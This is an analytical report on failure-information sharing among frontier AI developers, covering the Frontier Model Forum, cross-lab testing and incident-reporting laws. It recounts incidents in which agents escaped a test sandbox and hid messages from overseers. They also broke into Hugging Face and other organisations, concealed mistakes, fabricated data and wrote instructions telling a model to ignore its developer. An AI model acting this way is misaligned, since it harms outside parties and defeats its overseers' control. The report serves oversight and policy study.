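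Developers do not have to wait for general guidance, because the Justice Department's business review procedure lets a company describe a planned activity and ask whether the department would currently intend to challenge it. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body for the electricity industry, did this in 2000 for an exchange of cybersecurity information. The department replied that it did not intend to sue, and the agencies built on that reply in their 2014 statement. A group of AI developers could likewise submit a detailed plan for pooling failure data. A favourable letter would not bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. Only Congress could protect developers from such suits, by passing either a new exemption or a version of the 2015 Act with definitions that cover failures without an attacker.

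## The Frontier Model Forum agreement between AI developers

In March 2025, six competing companies agreed to tell one another about certain dangers in their most advanced AI models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were then the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry non-profit that runs the exchange, and still were in June 2026. According to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining what they could share and arranging legal protections. Sharing under the agreement is voluntary.

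### What members may share

The information must concern risks specific to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and fall into one of three categories. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines them as follows:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses or exploitable flaws that may compromise a model's "safety, security, or intended functionality". Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data a model learns from.
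- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers are and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Forum does not build models, so it does not compete with its members, but it is less independent of them than MITRE is of the airlines and carmakers whose data MITRE holds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each member company, and revenue of $3 million for 2025. Nobody from outside the industry sits on the board, whereas the US government has a vote in the carmakers' scheme.

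### Nine permitted uses

A company that receives information may use it for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum published in May 2026.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training to close known safety gaps, including with synthetic data |
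| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including exercises in which testers attack the model |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Study responsible development and support independent testing |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
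| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot abnormal behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair flaws in its own systems |

Limits on use matter as much as limits on access because the recipients are the sender's closest rivals. Suppose one developer finds 500 prompts that get its model to give dangerous chemistry advice, and sends the prompts and the model's answers to the other five. A recipient is allowed to run the prompts on its own model and train the model to refuse them. It is not allowed to use the answers to make its model better at chemistry, or to tell customers that the sender's model failed 500 times. Access controls cannot prevent either abuse because the recipient is authorized to have the data.

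The sender would struggle to detect a breach, since it cannot inspect a rival's training data. The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement mention no audits of how members use the information and no penalties for misusing it. Some permitted uses also bring commercial benefits. For example, a developer that trains its agents to resist malicious emails makes them both safer and easier to sell to banks. The airlines' 2024 statement on aircraft data similarly left the boundary between safety and reliability undefined.

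### What the companies have exchanged

The exchange began with advance briefings. Before Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its reports on malicious users, the Forum helped them notify researchers at the other companies.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had since shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate purpose or an attack. For example, a request to find flaws in software could come from the software's owner or from an attacker. These prompts are well suited to joint work because a developer that blocks too many of them loses honest customers to its rivals.

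A more visible result is a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A shared scale lets a recipient decide which reports to deal with first. The Forum has yet to establish whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

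The Forum has not published how many items members have shared, how many came from each company or how quickly recipients fixed the flaws. In May 2026, it called the first year's results "promising" and said the exchange had led to concrete improvements, but named none. It promised further updates, although the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists no later report on the exchange.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, would probably object to counting items. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that such channels should focus on "signal rather than volume". The government's AIS system for sharing cyber threats supports this view, since one company supplied most of its growth in 2024. But outsiders know this only because an inspector general published the figures. If one member supplied nearly everything in the Forum's exchange, outsiders could not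 tell. The Forum could publish how many flaws members repaired after a warning, and how long repairs typically took, without revealing any jailbreaks.

The Forum also plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to explore exchanges with governments. Sharing with non-members matters because full membership requires a track record of safety, which gives members some assurance about who receives the jailbreaks they share but excludes the developers that may most need the warnings.

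### Which failures fit the categories

It is unclear how much the first category covers. A flaw that compromises a model's "intended functionality" could literally mean almost any failure. But every example the Forum gives involves an attempt to bypass safeguards, and the Forum says the agreement is meant to manage key risks to national security and public safety. The table applies both the wording and that purpose to specific failures.

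| Failure | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent | Yes | It defeats a safeguard and concerns a weapon |
| Hidden instructions in an email make an agent delete a customer's files | Probably | The email is an adversarial input |
| An agent deletes a customer's files by mistake | Unclear | The model did not work as intended, but nobody attacked it |
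| An agent gets around a block on deleting files | Unclear, with a stronger case | It may show a dangerous degree of autonomy |
| A model flatters its users | Probably not | The harm is usually spread thinly, with no attacker |
| A coding agent hides a failed test and reports success | Unclear | It depends on whether the deception could lead to large-scale harm |
| A chatbot invents a return period | No | It is an ordinary error |

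Some of these answers depend on context. Exploiting a model's sycophancy is a jailbreak technique if it gets the model to break a safety rule. If a model conceals an error during a test of its ability to build weapons, the developer may approve a dangerous model, so the case for sharing that failure is much stronger than for a hidden bug in a shopping website.

A company lawyer who is unsure whether the agreement covers a failure can easily decide against sharing it, because the agreement does not oblige the company to share anything. If the failure is not covered, the agreement's protections for confidentiality and intellectual property might not apply to the shared information. Unclear wording therefore probably reduces sharing, especially of the agent failures in the middle of the table.

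### The case for and against a narrow scope

The Forum chose a narrow scope. It argues that defined categories bring together the teams building technical solutions and give them information they can act on. With a vague mandate, members could send one another too many reports that lack context, while a particular warning might never reach the people who needed it. Companies are also more likely to keep taking part if the work stays manageable, and a short list of technical subjects is easier to defend under antitrust law.

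It made sense to start with a narrow agreement. A team working on biological weapons has little use for thousands of reports of wrong return periods, and the six companies might never have signed a broader agreement.

A list of known dangers does little to help developers find new ones. The close calls near Reagan airport looked routine until someone compared thousands of them. Similarly, an agent that deletes files by mistake may have the same fault as one that will later disable a company's backups. Developers will miss the connection if each treats its own case as an ordinary bug.

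The Forum prefers voluntary sharing of near misses to compulsory reporting, but its own channel clearly covers them only when they involve an attack or could cause large-scale harm. A near miss by an agent that misbehaves could therefore fall outside both systems. The Forum could fix this by adding a defined category for agents that overstep their limits, without opening the channel to every bug.

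Deployers are not part of the agreement unless they are members of the Forum. Amazon and Microsoft, which run other developers' models in their own services, take part as members. A bank or a shop neither contributes to the exchange nor receives warnings from it. If six developers know about a jailbreak that works on the shop's chatbot, the shop depends on the developer of its model to fix the model or pass on the warning. Likewise, the shop's complaint files can reach rival developers only if that developer obtains them and is allowed to forward them.

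### Using the channel against model copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a "student" model learns from a rival's "teacher" model without permission. The word "adversarial" distinguishes this from the standard practice of distilling a company's own model into a smaller, cheaper version.

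Sharing could help developers detect someone copying their models, because that person can spread requests across many accounts and several developers. Each developer sees only some of the requests, and they may look like ordinary work. The companies may recognise a single operation if they compare the wording of the prompts or the accounts' technical details. The Forum's "threats" category can cover such copying if members treat access that breaks their terms of use as unauthorised.

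There is a safety argument for doing so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* points out that a student model can acquire its teacher's abilities without its safety measures. Meserole added that if whoever trained the student then releases it openly, anyone can use those abilities without safeguards. For example, a model trained on another's answers to hard programming questions might become good at breaking into computers without learning to refuse requests to do so.

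The commercial interest is just as clear. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington national security think tank, describes distillation as intellectual property theft and a serious business risk. Many of the Chinese models that allegedly learned from American ones are cheaper or free. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that people largely accept distillation by researchers who are not trying to build commercial competitors. Whether distillation is acceptable under that standard depends on competition rather than danger.

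A company that copied a model without permission and then added excellent safeguards would pose much less of a safety risk, but would take just as many customers. A ban based on terms of service would still apply to it. The exchange therefore serves both safety and commercial aims, and without published results it is impossible to know which has mattered more. Because the three companies' interests were aligned, the exchange is weak evidence that they would be as willing to share their own embarrassing failures.

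Sharing suspicions about customers also risks harming legitimate ones, which sharing jailbreaks does not. The Forum acknowledges that each method of adversarial distillation also has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. If one developer wrongly suspects a university research group and the others act on its warning, the group could lose access to three of the leading models at once. FDD warns that sharing large amounts of user data could also expose the companies to antitrust action. Two months after the exchange became public, Meserole was still asking for clearer legal guidance, and thought guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

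### Testing each other's models

Developers can also learn about a rival's failures by testing its models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company ran its own internal safety tests through the other's API, the connection that business customers use. Both relaxed some external safeguards on their models that would otherwise have blocked certain tests.

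OpenAI tested how the Claude models handled conflicting instructions, whether they resisted jailbreaks, and whether they made up facts or schemed against their operators. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and made more false statements. Counting only false answers would have hidden how differently the two companies had balanced accuracy against usefulness.

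Anthropic focused on simulated situations where a model could misbehave over many steps. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about biological weapons. Anthropic also found that every model except o3, including its own, tended to flatter users to some degree, sometimes going along with their delusions. The Forum's categories probably don't cover this failure.

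Pooled failure counts can make the developer that monitors its models most closely look worst. Testing avoids this problem because one team can run the same test on both companies' models. The tester also needs no customer data.

Still, the models were responding to invented situations, so the tests cannot measure how often a failure occurs in real use. Each company also knew its own models better than the other's, which may have affected how well its tests worked. Access also depends on goodwill. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, although Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing. Both companies published results for models already on sale, so the exercise could not stop either from releasing a model with a serious fault.

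### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could set common rules for reporting failures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the three companies' work on 15 September 2026. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the companies were already discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for coordination in September.

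Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA is a private body supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to it. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. Brokers must report certain kinds of misconduct to FINRA within 30 days and send it statistics on customer complaints every quarter. A similar rule for AI developers would produce regular figures on the ordinary failures that the Forum's agreement mostly leaves out.

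The AI body would start without the legal backing that FINRA has. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later in September that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They had first wanted federal involvement, but a draft White House order stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes the delay to public opposition from the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in.

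According to the same account, the Authority would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also support outside testing before release, accredit auditors and work out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The accounts do not specify who would receive the incident reports. Other developers would learn little if only the Authority's staff saw them. Sending them to every member could make the system work like the Forum's channel, but with a duty to contribute.

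Critics question who would write the rules and whether anyone would enforce them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Makers of open models similarly worry that standards written by their largest competitors could become a barrier to entry. Bill Gates argued in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said companies and politicians sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern.

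As of late September, the companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The working group had not decided who could join or whether the Authority would test models itself, as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does. The group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. Nobody had set out what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

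## What developers learned from one another's incidents in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum publishes little about the information its members share, so the best evidence on whether one developer's disclosure helps another comes from incidents that became public in 2026. In the clearest case, Anthropic learned of a failure at OpenAI, began searching its own records two days later and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

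### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. It meant each agent to work alone and offline, but agents found ways to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of answers to the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

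| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the server that held the messages, which happens to erase them |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
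| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face went public first, on 16 July, describing an attack by an autonomous AI agent, and that OpenAI needed four more days to trace the attack to its own models. OpenAI's alert came from its monitoring of login credentials. The company also has monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods by studying this incident.

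The warning from late May never reached the leaders of OpenAI's security team, so when the team dealt with the outage in July, its leaders did not know that agents had been using the server to communicate. The team fixed the faults it could see, and the tests resumed. At Reagan airport, too, someone had the relevant information, but it had not reached anyone with the authority to act on it.

### What OpenAI published

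OpenAI released its account in stages. Its first statement, on 21 July, left so many questions unanswered that journalists pressed Greg Brockman, the company's president, who said OpenAI was still investigating. A week later, Hugging Face published a 23-page report that OpenAI had contributed to, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own statement, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published an independent review of the models' behaviour.

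The August material is mainly narrative, with some counts and short extracts from the agents' reasoning. Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of those agents later took part in the attack. Some agents refused, including one that reasoned the activity was "clearly unethical".

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also found the board more often when OpenAI let them reason at great length. Another developer could therefore list the tasks its own models have never solved and check the longest runs on those tasks first.

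Rival developers cannot calculate an overall failure rate from the published numbers. Of the agents on the message board, 58% joined the attack, but rivals would also need to know how many agents never found the board. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI removed some quantitative detail from the review to protect its intellectual property.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic writes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began its review "in response to this incident", meaning the one OpenAI had disclosed. OpenAI's brief first statement was enough to prompt the review, which started on 23 July, before Hugging Face published its long report and a month before OpenAI published its own.

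The search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude, Anthropic's model, could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day and had identified three incidents by the end of the second. In six runs, the earliest of them in April, models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that provided the test environment, had left the internet connection open, although the test instructions described a simulation with no internet access.

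In the most serious incident, four runs obtained a real company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran during the hour or so it was online. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. It published its account on 30 July.

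The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months, and nobody outside the company was likely to point it out. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, finding it took two days. From OpenAI's disclosure, any developer with stored traces could learn to check them for cases in which a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed.

OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment, while Anthropic's had used a connection that people had left open by mistake, so copying OpenAI's repair would not have fixed Anthropic's problem. Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 per 100,000, but that rate reflects one firm's configuration error and is a poor guide to the rate at other developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's later search found four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner.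 If a testing firm works for several developers, warning its other clients may be more urgent than publishing a report.

Anthropic's account also shows that a brief disclosure can lead readers to check the wrong tests. Anthropic wrote that it checked two sets of test tasks with particular care because the OpenAI incident had happened during a test called CyberGym. In its August account, OpenAI identified the test as ExploitGym and mentioned CyberGym only as a related test that another company was running when OpenAI's agents broke into that company's application. The discrepancy mattered little for Anthropic because it had searched widely, but a company that checked only the named test could have missed its own incidents.

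### What a transcript added

In July Anthropic blamed the incidents more on faulty test setups than on its models' values, because the models had mostly believed their targets were simulated. Anthropic also reported that the models behaved differently from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether the internet was real, then convinced itself that it was not. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

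Anthropic later tested the explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour by editing the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. A mistaken belief therefore cannot fully explain the behaviour, and correcting the test instructions would not be enough to fix it. Anthropic now described the actions as misaligned, though narrow in scope.

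Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on the analysis. Another developer can put its own model in the same situation and see whether it stops, which no written summary would allow. Investigators of EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's assistant, had no such record.

### The wiki that outside researchers found

After July, Anthropic built an automatic check that blocks an action and alerts a person when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This kind of check is less useful when a model misuses web access it was given.

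On 4 September 2026, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that anyone could edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents and rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that over six weeks, agents using 3,700 different names shared test answers and discussed ways around their restrictions.

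OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. OpenAI's August account described agents leaving notes on outside systems for other agents to find. A rival reading that account could have learned about the behaviour, but not that agents had filled a stranger's website with thousands of messages.

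Because the posts were public, other people could search for more. Within hours of the report, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) noted hints that other wikis were affected. By 10 September the researchers had added 10 websites to their report. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reported that a group of volunteers said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds were small, and much of the evidence lacked independent confirmation.

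The volunteers could read the messages but usually could not tell which company ran the agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers thought the agents on the newly found sites were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, because the agents on the new sites had permission to use the web. Each developer could help settle the question by searching its own logs for the affected sites' addresses, without showing the logs to anyone.

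Jack Clark of Anthropic, a rival developer, discussed the wiki report in his newsletter, *Import AI 472*, three days after it appeared. He argued that more capable agents will increasingly create their own ways to communicate, and that this could help them develop goals their developers do not want (Clark, 2026). Anthropic announced a search of its own records after the Hugging Face intrusion, but no developer is known to have done so because of the wiki report.

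### OpenAI's framework for disclosing misalignment

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the rules it had promised after the wiki report. They cover how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models misbehave. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

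| Track | When OpenAI will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Later, possibly with an initial notice first |

The slowest track will generally cover complex cases that involve third parties. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably be on that track, so the public may wait longest for accounts of incidents that harm outsiders. Security and legal obligations can also delay the details.

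The criteria for disclosure leave much to judgement. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters, and wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Employees overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leaders, but this might not have helped with the wiki, since Reuters reported that the leaders had known about it and stayed silent.

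OpenAI published six reports along with the framework:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer.
- Models in training concealed mistakes, invented missing historical data and hid differences between sources.
- A model looked for other people's exposed access keys, then fabricated earnings figures when it could not get the real ones.
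- Models uploaded task files to public websites on two occasions without asking the user.
- Models used an internal software server to exchange requests and answers between separate training runs.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public websites, despite instructions to use only local files.

Several of these would qualify as control incidents because the models broke limits that people had set. The second is closer to ordinary dishonesty, such as a coding agent hiding a failed test, which the Forum's private channel may not cover. OpenAI's public scheme is broader in this respect than the private channel it shares with its rivals.

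A developer could use most of these descriptions to search its own records, for instance for uploads that no user requested. It could not tell from them how common the failures are. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI found 27 affected summaries in the first case, but calculating a rate would also require the number examined.

The deadlines also do nothing to speed up detection, since a six-day deadline helps only after someone has found the problem. Fried and Sabin date one of the uploads to October, while OpenAI says it observed all six behaviours in the six months before publication. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice that upload.

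### The three cases compared

Outsiders went public before OpenAI did in both the Hugging Face and wiki cases, while Anthropic found its own incidents by searching stored records.

| Case | Who detected it | Time to detection | Time to tell those affected | What became public | Known response by other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 8 for OpenAI | Within 2 days of OpenAI's alert | Narrative, some counts, extracts from traces | Anthropic searched its records |
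| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Anthropic | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 days, with one organisation still out of reach | Narrative, counts with a denominator, one transcript | None |
| DSEwiki | Outside researchers, though OpenAI reportedly knew | Unclear | Unclear | The agents' posts, then OpenAI's confirmation | Clark's public comment |

The times for Hugging Face are counted from the break-in on 11 July. OpenAI's alert came 68 days after the first message between agents in May.

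### What an earlier warning could have done

Anthropic's review suggests that developers could help one another by sharing much less data than a full trace, much sooner. In late May, an OpenAI team knew that agents it had meant to keep offline were getting online. If OpenAI had told Anthropic just this, Anthropic could have begun its search almost two months earlier. It might have found the April incidents by June and closed the open connection before other models used it.

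This assumes that Anthropic would have responded to a private warning as it did to a public scandal. By 23 July the Hugging Face attack was international news, which gave any developer a strong reason to check for a similar problem. A confidential note about an odd test result might have sat unanswered. A sharing scheme that relies on such notes would therefore need to require recipients to reply, for example by stating whether they have searched their records and what period the search covered.

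Explaining why a model misbehaved takes more evidence, and companies have reasons to choose extracts that favour their own explanation. An outside reviewer can read the traces without every competitor receiving them. METR and Redwood Research did this for the Hugging Face incident, and in July Anthropic was discussing a similar review in which METR would see all the transcripts from Anthropic's three incidents. Such a reviewer has some of the advantages of a neutral host, but in the Hugging Face review OpenAI still controlled which figures were published, and its rivals had to rely on what was released.

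## Reporting failures to governments, and what other developers get back

Anthropic searched its records in July 2026 because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its incident. A growing number of laws instead require developers to report failures to governments, usually in confidence. These reports help other developers only if officials pass on information from them. According to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026), only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in November 2025. China's rule mainly concerns illegal content. New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled on California's.

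| Scheme | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | EU authorities |
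| US federal guidance (voluntary) | A control incident | None in law | Affected parties, the government and the public |

### What the state laws count as an incident

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It does not require failure reports from a developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing, or from a bank or shop that runs someone else's model, but any member of the public may send in a report. The law encourages but does not require the developers it covers to report incidents with their models below the limit.

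A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or copies them out, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

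"Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Reporting deadlines vary more, with New York allowing 72 hours and California 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A federal standard could spare developers some duplicate reporting, since New York and California can both accept one in place of their own. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes that power in New York's case.

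### Why the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold

OpenAI's agents left a sealed test, reached the internet and broke into another company's systems, but California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The officials are right about three of the four categories in the law's definition of a reportable incident.

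| Category | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | No | Nobody died or was injured |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control | No | OpenAI arguably lost control, but again nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer | Doubtful | Several conditions must all hold |

Arnold and Llerena consider whether the incident fits the last category. The agents did bypass OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have been using every available means to solve the task, without trying to hide anything from OpenAI. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the harm was limited and far from mass casualties. Arnold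 and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI described the agents' message board in detail. The board is good evidence of unauthorised communication, which is not the same as deceiving the developer.

The definition also requires a developer to know a great deal before it can tell whether it must report. It usually takes an investigation to establish whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena would instead require developers to report what is most likely to change a government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failure of safeguards, even if no harm followed. They argue that a lower threshold would add little burden for developers because the report is so short.

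Anthropic's three incidents probably fall short too, because its models mostly believed their targets were simulated, which makes deception harder to argue. Pho reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thought Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's earlier, broader bill.

### Where a California report goes

A report under SB 53 must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's office will ask for the same four items, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. These items would not be enough to diagnose a fault. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report could leave open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what the agents had been told to do, and whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before.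 In OpenAI's case, someone had, since one of its teams had seen agents online in late May.

A short statement can still be useful, as when OpenAI's first disclosure warned Anthropic. The bigger obstacle is that SB 53 gives other developers no right to see reports. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. The law also exempts reports from public-records requests.

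OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July. If the intrusion had qualified, New York's reporting deadline would have expired on 23 July and California's on 4 August. Anthropic began its search on 23 July because the news was public. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with a state, Anthropic would have known from Hugging Face that some AI agent had attacked it, but not that the agent had escaped from a rival's safety test.

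California will give other developers anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must report every year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. An incident from February 2027 might therefore not appear until January 2028, when its developer may already have replaced the model. There may also be very few incidents to aggregate, because the threshold is high. Engineers would learn almost nothing from a total of one or two, and adding detail could identify the company.

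The state also collects information about models available only within the company that built them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries, and the provision on forwarding reports does not mention them. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits because developers tend to run their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards. The Hugging Face agents included one built on an unreleased model.

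California may widen its rules. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's life and let the state order an emergency shutdown, all of which still need legislation (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and argue that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The evidence from July indicates that the current definition does not ensure this.

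### The EU's deadlines and confidentiality rules

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold than 50 casualties. Its "serious incidents" include a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Wei and Heim consider this definition somewhat ambiguous.

A code of practice sets out in more detail what developers of the most capable general-purpose models should do. As the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, summarises it, a company that signs the code must:

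- look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports and incident databases;
- give deployers, users and others a clear way to report incidents to it;
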